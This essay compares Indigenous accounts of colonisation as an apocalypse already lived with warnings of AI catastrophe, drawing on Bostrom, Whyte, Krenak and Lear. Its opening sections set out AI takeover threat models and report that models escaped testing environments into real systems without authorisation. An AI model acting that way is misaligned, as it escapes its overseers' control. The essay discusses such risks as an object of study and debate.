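# Indigenous claims that apocalypse has already happened, and what they mean for warnings of AI catastrophe

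## Two ways of speaking about the end of the world

Many Indigenous scholars and writers hold that colonisation ended their peoples' worlds, so that they now live after an apocalypse or still inside one. They are describing events that happened to specific peoples in specific places. Philosophers and AI researchers use a different vocabulary to warn that advanced artificial intelligence could end the world for everybody, in a single future event.

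### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they put at risk) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). Victims of an endurable disaster can recover from it or learn to live with it. A terminal disaster kills them or permanently cripples their prospects, so Bostrom counts permanent enslavement as terminal. Combining scope and intensity gives six categories, which he filled with examples.

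| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

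Bostrom returned to the second half of that definition a decade later in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which lists four classes of existential risk. Human extinction is only one of them. Humanity might also survive but stagnate for ever, for instance by never recovering from a collapse. It might reach the height of its technical powers in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Or it might reach a good state and then ruin it permanently. Bostrom remarked that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction.

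Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, put the idea more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. Ord names three routes to it: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent dystopia. Philosophers still argue over the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether the definition should refer to lost potential or instead to lost expected value, which weighs each possible future by its probability. But on all these accounts, extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and some other kinds leave people alive.

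Bostrom justifies giving this class of disaster its own name with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while extinction would prevent all later generations from existing.

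Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average, a hundred million lives. Bostrom concluded that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should usually put avoiding existential catastrophe first.

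Arguments like this are a main support for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. People can fear extinction without being longtermists, since it would also kill everyone now alive.

### How AI could cause such a catastrophe

Bostrom's list included machine intelligence from the start. In his 2002 example, engineers build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and tell it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The system doesn't need malice to do this, because people are in the way of its goal and it is strong enough to prevail.

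Current versions of the worry involve more ordinary steps. Companies build systems that do most intellectual work better than people, including designing AI, so each generation helps to build a stronger one. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems have the goals their makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. If a badly aligned system also gains enough access to computers, money and machinery, people may no longer be able to switch it off. If its plans are incompatible with human survival, humanity goes extinct. Otherwise, people might live on indefinitely under systems they cannot overrule, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

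"AI catastrophe" here means a disaster in which advanced AI kills all or most people, or permanently takes control from them. The term only partly overlaps with Bostrom's. If an AI disaster killed nine in ten people and the survivors rebuilt, it would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known public warning, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the technology,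 also signed.

The same warning reached a far larger public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Earlier resignations had reached far fewer people. Fortune (2026) reported 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's parting post from OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Fortune judged that the argument had hardly changed, though its audience had. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems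 without authorisation.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was above 10%, and he added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", one of the few references in the exchange to existential catastrophes other than extinction.

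These are personal judgements, and nobody can check a figure like 10% against a record of past cases. Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also thought the risk from present systems was low. Critics cited by Axios suspect the companies of talking up their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the leading firms. The newsletter Interconnects offered a simpler explanation of the spread, that "fear sells". Even so, the subject has entered politics. Headlines that autumn in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported a new dialogue on AI between the United States and China, lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, and midterm elections that favoured candidates who back regulation.

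### Without precedent, and for everyone alike

People who give these warnings tend to describe the catastrophe as unprecedented. Bostrom told the journal Global Policy that existential risk is "something that has never happened in all of human history". Ord writes in *The Precipice* that humanity now has, for the first time, the power to destroy itself. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and wars by trial and error, because such things happened many times, but that neither biology nor culture has prepared anyone for an existential disaster. If the new dangers are, as he later put it, "threats we have no track record of surviving", history offers little guidance on how to face them.

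They also describe it as a threat to everyone alike. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that endangers humankind as a whole. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all", and Hubinger wrote of "all humans". Few of them state outright that every group is in the same position facing such a disaster, or would suffer equally on the way to it. But a "we" that covers the whole species doesn't distinguish between groups, so a reader naturally assumes that everyone shares the danger on the same terms.

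Both ideas are open to challenge from people whose own history includes the end of a world.

### Indigenous peoples and settler colonialism

Indigenous peoples are, roughly, peoples whose ancestors lived in a territory before colonisers or the founders of the present state arrived, and who still see themselves as distinct peoples with ties to that land. Examples include the Māori of Aotearoa New Zealand, the Maya of Guatemala, the Inuit of the Arctic and the Potawatomi of the North American Great Lakes. The term has no single official definition, and the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, does not define it.

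The "s" on "Peoples" in that title took about three decades of struggle to win, the Anishinaabe critic Grace Dillon recalls in the interview *Taking the Fiction Out of Science Fiction* (Dillon and Neves, 2021). The plural matters in law and politics because each people can claim its own land and government. Dillon's own nations, Bay Mills in Michigan and Garden River in Ontario, belong together, though the US-Canada border separates them.

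Some Indigenous authors are wary of the word "Indigenous". *Indigeneity as a Post-Apocalyptic Genealogical Metaphor* (2024), by an anthropologist of highland Maya descent, uses lowercase "indigeneity" for the category that colonisation created as the opposite of "Western" and "modern". Nobody in the Americas needed a common name for all the people already there until outsiders arrived. The paper uses "Indigeneity" with a capital letter for an identity that people assert for themselves, through a living connection to ancestors, ancestral ways and a place.

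Settler colonialism is colonisation in which the newcomers stay, take the land and replace the authority of the people already there. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are the usual examples. Some empires send out only a few officials and traders to extract goods or labour, but settlers want the land for themselves, and the people living on it are an obstacle. The historian Patrick Wolfe described this as a drive towards "elimination". In *Indigenous Genocide and Reanimation, Settler Apocalypse and Hope* (2023), the Dakota scholar Kim TallBear builds on his work and explains that elimination can spare individuals. A state can destroy a people as a people by taking its land, its children and its power to govern itself, while some of its members live on and merge into the settler population.

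Not every Indigenous people has experienced colonisation in this form. The Maya anthropologist's family comes from a country where a minority of European descendants and assimilated people of mixed ancestry dominates an Indigenous majority. The essay therefore uses the broader term "coloniality" for the worldwide order of power that followed Columbus.

### The past-apocalypse claim

The past-apocalypse claim is that colonisation already ended the worlds of many Indigenous peoples. A "world" here is a people's whole way of living, made up of its land, relations, institutions and the ideas that make sense of its life. The survivors and their descendants have lived in the aftermath. As the Anishinaabe scholar Lawrence Gross puts it, "Indians survived the apocalypse".

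Gross's line appears in an essay by the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte. Writers who make the claim do so in different ways. Dillon's term is "Native Apocalypse", and Literary Hub's *Writing Toward a Definition of Indigenous Futurism* reproduces a 2012 passage in which Dillon describes the task as recovering ancestral traditions in order to adapt to the world after it. Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) argues that ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia. On that view, the crisis is still going on. TallBear argues that the destruction of Indigenous peoples, and of the lands, waters and animals they lived with, eventually leads to a planetary apocalypse that reaches the settlers too.

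Whyte was writing about climate change, and so for the most part was TallBear when speaking of the planet. Their quarrel with the usual way of announcing a catastrophe carries over to AI all the same. Whoever says that the end of the world has never happened has already decided whose world counts. And whoever says that "we" face it together puts peoples who have been through such an ending, often at the hands of the ancestors or governments of those now giving the warning, into one undivided group with everyone else. A manifesto from 2020 turns the complaint into a question. Benally (2020), in *Rethinking the Apocalypse*, asks why people can imagine the end of the world but not the end of colonialism. (Some publications of the text credit the Diné activist Klee Benally, and others leave it anonymous.)

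Taken literally, the two positions are compatible. No past disaster has killed every human being, and the past-apocalypse claim doesn't require one to have done so. The two sides disagree about how to classify the destruction of a people, and about what follows from that classification. Bostrom's table puts it under "local", one box above existential risk, and he mentions in passing that several "Indian nations" met that fate. For the members of those nations, the destruction was not local, because it encompassed everything they had. If Bostrom's classification is right, the histories of those nations are tragic, but we can learn little from them about a danger to the species. But if Gross and Whyte are right to speak of worlds that ended, people now alive already know something about how a world ends, who brings it about and what it takes to live on afterwards.

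## What colonisation destroyed

The claim that apocalypse has already happened rests on events historians can study, though often only through the colonisers' records. The largest of these events took place in the Americas after Columbus landed in 1492.

### The Americas after 1492

Nobody took a census of the whole Americas before Europeans arrived, so *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) uses 119 population estimates published by other scholars, covering seven regions. Some are based on colonial sources such as tribute lists, baptism records and reports on the size of armies, and others on the remains of houses and fields. The estimates vary enormously, and Koch and colleagues did not try to judge which were better.

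| Region | Lowest estimate (millions) | Highest estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola, in the Caribbean | 0.06 | 8 |
| Mexico | under 3 | over 52 |
| Central America | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| Inca territory | 4.1 | 43.8 |
| Amazonia | 1 | 20 |
| United States and Canada | 0.9 | 18 |
| Rest of South America | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The lowest regional figures add up to about 11 million people and the highest to about 158 million. Koch and colleagues used a computer to add the figures in every possible combination, about 2 × 10^28 in all. The median total was 60.5 million, and half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Europe at the time had 70 to 88 million people.

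There were too few regional figures for 1600 to repeat the exercise, and none for Amazonia, so the researchers used the median of published totals for the whole hemisphere, which was six million. Subtracting that from 60.5 million gives a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90%, with a range of 87% to 92%. In an article for general readers, The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), they put the toll at 56 million, about a tenth of everyone then alive. The Second World War killed more people, but only about 3% of the world's population.

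The subtraction gives the fall in population rather than the number of deaths, because people were also born during that century and fewer births caused part of the fall. Still, two continents lost a share of their people fairly close to the share killed in Parfit's imaginary war.

### How firm the numbers are

Some historians doubt that anyone can say how many people lived in the Americas in 1492. The historian Sean Manning argues in *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (Book and Sword, 2025) that published estimates differ by a factor of about 20 and that nobody has a good way to choose between them. Most rely on long chains of reasoning from travellers' stories and colonial counts. The guesses also have a minimum, because later censuses found at least some people, but no maximum, so any average of them is skewed upwards. Henige's *Numbers From Nowhere* had earlier made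 a similar case against the high estimates, which he thought rested on sparse and often wrong data.

Amazonia shows why averaging population estimates can mislead. Some archaeologists think people farmed large parts of it in 1492, and others think they mostly hunted, fished and kept a few gardens. If either side is right, an estimate halfway between theirs is wrong.

The statistician who writes the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science objected that Koch and colleagues seem to have treated the errors in different regions as independent. On that assumption, an underestimate for Peru will often offset an overestimate for Mexico, and extreme totals are rare. But a scholar who trusts Spanish tribute lists in one region will probably trust them in the next, so the errors are correlated and the real uncertainty is wider than the published range. The blog's rough alternative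 is 25 to 125 million.

Ancient DNA has not settled how many people lived in the Caribbean before contact. An analysis of DNA from ancient skeletons, reported by Harvard Medical School, suggests that only 10,000 to 50,000 people lived on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. Recent historical scholarship had put Hispaniola alone at 250,000 to one million, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The genetic estimate looks too low, though, because a Spanish census cited by Koch and colleagues found 60,000 Indigenous people on Hispaniola in 1508, after more than a decade of colonial rule and disease.

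Estimates of the percentage lost vary less than estimates of the total, because six million survivors are a small share of any large starting population. An older, widely used estimate of about 40 million still implies a loss of 85%. Only the lowest estimates give a much smaller percentage. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 1939 estimate implies a loss of 29%, but he relied on counts made after the epidemics, which exclude the people who had already died.

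Manning also suspects that arguing about totals lets people avoid the specific events, which are "usually pretty well known and pretty horrible".

### Disease and what came with it

Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to epidemics. People in the Americas had no acquired immunity to smallpox, measles or influenza because they had never been exposed to them. A new disease could easily kill 30% of such a population. If eight new diseases arrive one after another and each kills 30% of the remaining people, about 6% of the original population survives (0.7^8).

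Scholars call this the "virgin soil" hypothesis. In *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022) compare it with a rival explanation in which disease is one cause among several, alongside war, killing, forced movement, famine and falling births. They regard the debate as open. A person with smallpox would stop being infectious before a ship of the time could cross the Atlantic, so it's hard to blame smallpox for the earliest losses. Lack of exposure can't explain everything either, because smallpox and measles still killed large numbers of Europeans after many centuries of contact. In support of the hypothesis, a single smallpox epidemic killed an estimated 30% to 50% of Mexico's people in 1520.

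The two explanations largely describe the same deaths. An epidemic left too few healthy people to bring in the harvest or nurse the sick, so hunger and neglect killed some who might have recovered. Colonisers enslaved survivors or forced them to work, and moved others into new settlements where infection spread easily. People in that condition could do little to defend their land. Smallpox had reached both the Aztec and the Inca states before the Spanish finished conquering them. Some writers on AI use these conquests as models of how a machine might take over.

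The Jemez people of New Mexico are a useful test case because archaeologists can date the collapse of their villages. Matthew Liebmann, who led the research, told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that Europeans first reached the region in 1539 but that mass death began only after 1620. By then, Franciscan priests had set up missions among the villages. SMU, a Texas university that took part in the study, reports that daily contact with the missions brought epidemics, violence and famine. The population fell from about 6,500 to under 900 within a few generations. Koch and colleagues cite the same research but place the loss in the hundred years after first contact, although the villages survived for about the first eighty of those years.

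Disease may have killed most of those who died, but other causes were much of the reason the toll was so high. This matters to the past-apocalypse claim because the people who make it hold colonisers responsible. If germs alone had done all the damage, the loss would look more like a natural disaster.

### The Potawatomi

In the United States and Canada, the Indigenous population kept falling long after 1600. Koch and colleagues cite estimates of one million people in 1800 and about half that at the low point in the 1930s. Over the same period, governments took most of the land that Indigenous peoples still held.

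The Potawatomi lived around Lake Michigan, where they fished, grew maize, gathered wild rice and made maple sugar, moving with the seasons. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed the president to offer eastern peoples land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. Three years later, in the Treaty of Chicago, Potawatomi leaders and their Ojibwe and Odawa allies gave up about five million acres and agreed to move west.

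The leader of one Potawatomi village at Twin Lakes, Indiana, refused to sign its land away, and in 1838 militiamen surrounded the village. They marched about 850 people some 660 miles to eastern Kansas. More than forty died on the two-month journey, most of them children. The Potawatomi remember it as the Trail of Death.

Kansas was prairie, with few of the plants, fish and trees that the Potawatomi had relied on, and many Potawatomi did not stay long. Under a treaty of 1861, one group took individual plots and United States citizenship, which is why their descendants are called the Citizen Potawatomi. Within a few years, many in the group had lost their plots through debt, unpaid taxes and fraud. The group bought a new reservation in what is now Oklahoma and moved again. The government then divided that reservation into plots too, and in 1891 it opened the remainder to settlers. Whyte is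 a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation.

Other Potawatomi hid, fled to Canada or negotiated permission to stay in Michigan. The seven federally recognised Potawatomi nations are now scattered from Michigan to Oklahoma.

### The Menominee

The Menominee stayed in their homeland but kept very little of it. Their name comes from the wild rice that grows in the shallow lakes of present-day Wisconsin and Upper Michigan, where they once held around ten million acres. Between 1831 and 1848 the United States acquired nearly all of this land by treaty, and the last treaty required the Menominee to leave for Minnesota. A delegation inspected the land there and thought it poor. The Menominee leader Oshkosh went to Washington to argue against the move, and in 1854 a new treaty let his people keep a piece of their old country on the Wolf River. The reservation now covers about 235,000 acres, between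 a fortieth and a fiftieth of the original territory, depending on where one draws the old boundaries.

Much of what the Menominee relied on lay outside the new boundary or depended on people who lived there. Lake sturgeon, central to their spring ceremonies, used to swim up the Wolf River to spawn at Keshena Falls, until dams downstream blocked them at the end of the nineteenth century.

In 1954 Congress went further and passed a law to end the Menominee tribe's legal existence. When it took effect in 1961, the reservation became an ordinary Wisconsin county. The hospital closed, and the Menominee had to sell lakeside plots to outsiders to pay their taxes. A campaign whose leaders included Ada Deer persuaded Congress to restore the tribe in 1973. Officials called the policy termination, and it is a clear case of the elimination that Wolfe described. If it had lasted, the Menominee nation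 might have disappeared even though many people of Menominee descent survived.

### Tasmania's false extinction

The Aboriginal people of Tasmania, in Australia, are the best-known example of a people who supposedly died out. Several thousand lived there when the British settled the island in 1803. As settlers took the grasslands for sheep in the 1820s, the two sides fought what became known as the Black War. The governor declared martial law in 1828, and in 1830 he sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people, but they caught almost nobody. A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, then persuaded most of the survivors to move to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast. About 200 went, and most of them died there. In 1847 the authorities moved the 47 who were left back to the Tasmanian mainland.

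One of those survivors, Truganini, died in 1876. Newspapers and officials announced that the Tasmanians were extinct, and textbooks repeated the claim for a century. The state museum displayed her skeleton until 1947.

The story that Aboriginal Tasmanians had died out was false. Aboriginal women, some of them kidnapped, had lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, and their descendants formed a community that never disappeared. Fanny Cochrane Smith, an Aboriginal woman who recorded songs on wax cylinders around 1900, also has many living descendants. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

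The error had practical effects, because a people that officially no longer exists cannot claim land or ask for the bones of its dead. People have also described the Taíno of the Caribbean as extinct. The New York Times (2020) reported that about 14% of the ancestry of people in Puerto Rico is Taíno. Ancestry doesn't prove that a community continued, but it does show that the Taíno were not wiped out. The claim that apocalypse has already happened depends on the difference between catastrophe and total extinction, because those who make it speak as survivors.

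### An age that begins in 1610

Two British geographers, Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin, proposed that the deaths in the Americas should mark a boundary in Earth's history. Many scientists think humans have started a new geological age, the Anthropocene, but disagree about when it began. Lewis and Maslin explained in the History News Network that a formal starting date needs evidence of lasting change to the whole planet and a "golden spike", a marker of a global event that geologists can date in rock, sediment or ice.

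*Defining the Anthropocene* (Lewis and Maslin, 2015) identifies two dates that meet the requirements for the start of the Anthropocene, 1610 and 1964. The 1964 date coincides with a peak in fallout from nuclear tests. The marker for 1610 is a dip in carbon dioxide in air trapped in Antarctic ice. Lewis and Maslin proposed that farmers died across the Americas and forest grew back over their empty fields, taking carbon out of the air. Koch and colleagues later tested this idea and calculated that people abandoned about 56 million hectares, and that the regrowth and its knock-on effects account for roughly half of the fall in carbon dioxide.

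The marker now looks doubtful. King, Bauska and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, measured a different Antarctic core and found a slow decline from about 1516 to 1670, with no sharp dip. They think a few faulty readings probably produced the 1610 minimum. A slow decline suits the forest explanation better, because trees cannot regrow fast enough to cause a sudden one. But the decline best matches models in which each person had used about seven hectares of land, while Koch and colleagues had estimated about one. King and colleagues also allow that natural cooling may have contributed.

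Heather Davis, a white settler Canadian, and Zoe Todd, who is Métis, had other reasons for wanting a colonial date. In *On the Importance of a Date, or Decolonizing the Anthropocene* (2017), they say they are not geologists and cannot judge the stratigraphy. They care about what a date would lead people to notice. The official working group preferred the mid-twentieth century, when graphs of population, fuel use and plastic all turn sharply upwards. Davis and Todd object that such graphs group everyone together as "humanity", including both the people who ran oil companies and the people who lost land to them. They argue that using 1610 would identify colonialism as a cause of the environmental crisis and give Indigenous thinkers more of a place in discussing it.

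They also draw on Whyte to argue that forced removal was already a kind of climate change, because it put people among unfamiliar plants, animals and weather. The Potawatomi march to Kansas fits that description well. Borders also make the present warming harder to live with, because people with treaty rights in one area cannot simply follow wild rice if it shifts north.

Davis and Todd's argument still holds after the new ice-core data, because it never depended on the exact shape of the carbon dioxide curve. Geologists, however, need a marker, and the working group eventually proposed a start in 1952, based on plutonium in the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario. In March 2024 the responsible committee rejected the proposal by twelve votes to four, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result. Some opponents said that such a late date ignored much older human influence,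 including farming and the colonisation of the Americas. "Anthropocene" is still widely used as an informal term, with no official start date.

The International Labour Organization estimates that about 476 million Indigenous people are alive today, around 6% of humanity. Roughly 70% live in Asia and the Pacific, and less than 2% live in the United States and Canada.

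## What it means to say that a world has ended

The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, neither of whom is Indigenous, distinguish the end of a world from the end of its people. *Is There Any World to Come?* (Danowski and Viveiros de Castro, 2015) describes any end of the world as a separation between a world and its inhabitants. If the inhabitants disappear, they leave a "world without us", which is how most people picture human extinction. If the world disappears and the inhabitants remain, the result is what they call "us without world".

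A people's world has many parts, and colonisation often destroyed some and spared others. Writers who say that apocalypse has already happened refer to at least four different losses: most of a people may die; the people may lose the power to govern itself; its relations with particular land, plants and animals may end; or the ideas it used to make sense of life may no longer be usable. Authors often move between these meanings without saying so, and whether the claim is true of a given people can depend on which loss the author means.

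### When most of a people die

The Yanomami live in the rainforest on the border between Brazil and Venezuela. According to Gaian Systems, they had no regular contact with Brazilian settlers until the middle of the twentieth century. The Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa describes epidemics among his people in *The Falling Sky*, which grew out of long conversations with his co-author, the French anthropologist Bruce Albert. Kopenawa uses one word, *xawara*, for measles, influenza, malaria, tuberculosis and the other diseases that white people brought. In a passage in Brazzil, he tells how the elders of long ago breathed the fumes of *xawara* for the first time and died "like poisoned fish in a dry pond".

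Ailton Krenak, a writer and activist of the Krenak people in south-eastern Brazil, became famous in 1987 when he painted his face black while speaking for Indigenous rights before the assembly that wrote Brazil's constitution (Silva and Carvalho, *Ailton Krenak*, 2024). In *Ideias para adiar o fim do mundo* ("Ideas to postpone the end of the world"), Krenak (2021) says that the world ended in the sixteenth century for the peoples who received the Europeans and died. He describes how a man could step onto a beach and leave a trail of death without knowing that he carried a plague. Krenak says he is not excusing the colonial conquests, but he thinks a world can end without anybody planning it. The machine in Bostrom's example could similarly kill people without malice.

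Mass death is the most straightforward of the four meanings and the closest to what people fear from AI. But it doesn't fully explain the claim that an apocalypse has already happened, because it applies most directly to the dead. People who say they are living after an apocalypse must also have lost something else.

### When a people can no longer govern itself

Whyte's idea of ancestral dystopia is mainly about power. He asks what Anishinaabe ancestors, including the Potawatomi, from the early years of the United States would make of the present. They governed themselves through a seasonal round, in which authority shifted among clans, lodges, bands and villages as the ecosystem changed through the year. American settlers assumed that they owned the land, made laws to end the seasonal round, saw no need to form kinship ties and dismissed women's leadership.

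Whyte thinks Anishinaabe ancestors would be horrified at how little their descendants can now decide. Anishinaabe people have worse health and less wealth than their neighbours, and less ability to protect their environment, set up trade or win a real say in government. He calls this "dramatically curtailed collective agency". He argues that many non-Indigenous Americans, by contrast, live in a present their ancestors would have fantasised about.

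Almost anybody's ancestors might be appalled by the present, so the ancestors' horror doesn't prove much by itself. A medieval monk would probably see modern France as a godless nightmare, but few people would call it a dystopia. Whyte's argument is stronger if it rests on the reason for the horror, which is that outsiders took away a people's power to decide how its own society would change.

This loss resembles the AI scenario in which people live on under systems they cannot overrule. But Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and Whyte does not assume that the one he describes is. He imagines the ancestors rooting for their descendants to find a way out.

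### When relations with a place stop

Whyte also reports, from conversations with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes in Washington state, that when colonial rule cuts a people off from a plant or animal that matters to them, the effect can be comparable to the extinction of that species. For example, sugar maples went on growing around Lake Michigan after 1838, so a count of the trees would not have shown a loss, but the Potawatomi families on the Kansas prairie could no longer tap them or teach their children how.

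A people's loss of access to a species is comparable to extinction but not the same. Extinction is final and affects everyone, whereas a people may one day regain access to a species that survives elsewhere. In *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now*, Whyte (2016) recalls first thinking that Indigenous conservation projects and the usual alarm about extinction had similar motives. He came to think that Indigenous conservationists care less about species in general than about particular plants and animals that have shared a place with their communities, often for many generations.

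In November 2015 a dam belonging to the mining company Samarco collapsed and released about 45 million cubic metres of iron-mining waste. Toxic mud covered the river Doce, which the Krenak people call Watu, their grandfather, and regard as a person. A year and a half later, Krenak told an audience in Lisbon that the river was in a coma and that his people were living in a world that had ended. He dates the end of the world to 2015 here and to the sixteenth century elsewhere because he is talking about different losses.

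### When ideas lose their use

The Crow of the northern Plains lived by hunting buffalo and fought the Sioux and other neighbours for the territory they needed. By the 1880s the buffalo had gone and the United States had confined the Crow to a reservation. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman. He said that the hearts of his people fell to the ground when the buffalo disappeared and that "after this nothing happened," and he would not discuss the years that followed.

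Taken literally, Plenty Coups's statement is false. He took up farming, testified before Congress and led delegations to Washington to defend Crow land. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear looks for a way in which the statement could be true. Lear was not Crow, though he later made many friends on the reservation.

His answer depends on a practice called counting coups. In its most admired form, a warrior planted a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and had to hold that position or die. Success in war determined children's names and wives' honours, and people prayed for it. On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but with no war between tribes it would not count as a coup.

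Lear uses the example of a customer who wants a buffalo burger to explain the difference between failing at something and being unable to attempt it. If the restaurant has run out, she can order one and not get it. But if restaurants no longer exist, nothing she says can be an order. The Crow had likewise lost even the chance to try and fail. On this reading, "nothing happened" means that nothing that mattered by Crow standards could happen any more. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

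In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009) says that Lear confused two kinds of loss, which he compares to losing someone you love and falling out of love. A bereaved person can't have the old life back but still sees why it was good, while someone who has fallen out of love can no longer understand the attraction. Lear's customer is like the bereaved person, since she can still miss restaurants. Dreyfus is right about the distinction, and Plenty Coups's grief suggests that he, like the customer, still knew what had been good about the old life. It's therefore safer to say that Crow ideas lost their use than that they lost their meaning.

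In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant, and that he was working out what the chief might have meant if he was saying something true. Lear's book makes a good case that a people can suffer this kind of loss, but it is weaker evidence of what the Crow went through.

*On Preservation*, an editorial in the literary magazine The Point, has since applied Lear's idea to AI. It argues that language models could do to "merit" what the reservation did to counting coups. If machines do most of the work, people may no longer be able to say what it means to deserve credit for it. This could happen without anyone dying or any machine seizing control, so it would not be an AI catastrophe in the sense used here. It would also probably do less damage than the Crow suffered, because modern societies hold a looser mixture of ideals,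 as the editorial acknowledges.

### Stress, stories and survival

Gross, whose line about surviving the apocalypse Whyte quotes, writes that Native Americans have seen the end of "their respective worlds", meaning that each people's world ended. He also named the condition that follows, "post-apocalypse stress syndrome", which extends the idea of post-traumatic stress from individuals to a whole society. Families, religious leaders and governments help people recover from an ordinary disaster, but an apocalypse leaves those institutions in ruins too, so violence, addiction and despair can pass from one generation to the next.

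The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing Lear's book for The New York Review of Books, lists much the same troubles but partly blames later governments, whose badly run reservations often made things worse. If he is right, a diagnosis that traces the stress only to one terrible event in the past would miss some of its causes.

Dillon discusses Gross's syndrome in the introduction to *Walking the Clouds*, her 2012 anthology of Indigenous science fiction. According to a reader's notes on the blog Twinkle's Happy Place, she pairs it with two Anishinaabe words, *aakozi* (being out of balance) and *bimaadiziwin* (being in balance). Stories are part of the treatment, and in *Intersectionality in climate fiction* Dillon describes storytellers as people who provide *mishkiki*, or medicine.

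"Native Apocalypse" began as one of five headings in that anthology, and Dillon told Neves that she meant the headings to be flexible. In a Native Apocalypse story, the catastrophe has usually happened already, and the characters have to work out how to live. Dillon connects these stories with "survivance", the Anishinaabe writer Gerald Vizenor's term for telling stories to overcome tragedy and victimhood. She says that people have been through genocide and that the important thing is "not to be subsumed" by it.

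Her example is *Moon of the Crusted Snow*, a 2018 novel by the Anishinaabe author Waubgeshig Rice. A northern community loses electricity and all contact with the outside world. It survives by returning to older rules, under which hunters share any moose or caribou with everyone, starting with the elders. In *Telling and Writing the End of the World*, Rice says that his strongest link to the world before European contact was his grandmother, who told him how earlier generations moved up and down the shore of Georgian Bay with the seasons.

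Other storytellers blame colonisers more directly. Whyte describes *Wakening*, a film by the Cree-Métis director Danis Goulet, in which "occupiers" have ruined the environment and made it illegal for anyone else to own land. A monster from Cree legend seems to be the villain until the heroine tells it that the occupiers have tricked it, and it turns on them. *Beyond the End*, a study of Indigenous futurist novels, similarly finds that disaster in these books starts when colonialism breaks the bonds between people, other beings and land.

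Fiction can't show that any of this happened, but it helps explain why the idea spread. The idea also appears outside fiction. David Lewis (2021), a historian and member of the Confederated Tribes of Grand Ronde in Oregon, wrote that he had felt for years that Native people were living in the post-apocalypse.

### Whether a world can end while its people survive

The Maya are a difficult case. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro, in *Há mundo por vir?* (*The Ends of the World*), count at least two ends in Maya history. The great cities declined between the seventh and tenth centuries, probably through war, revolt, drought and exhausted soil. The Spanish conquest later brought slavery and epidemics. Yet the Maya population is growing, their language flourishes and their world, the pair write, still resists. Verso's *Eduardo Viveiros de Castro* quotes the pair's description of the peoples of the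 Americas as "veritable end-of-the-world experts".

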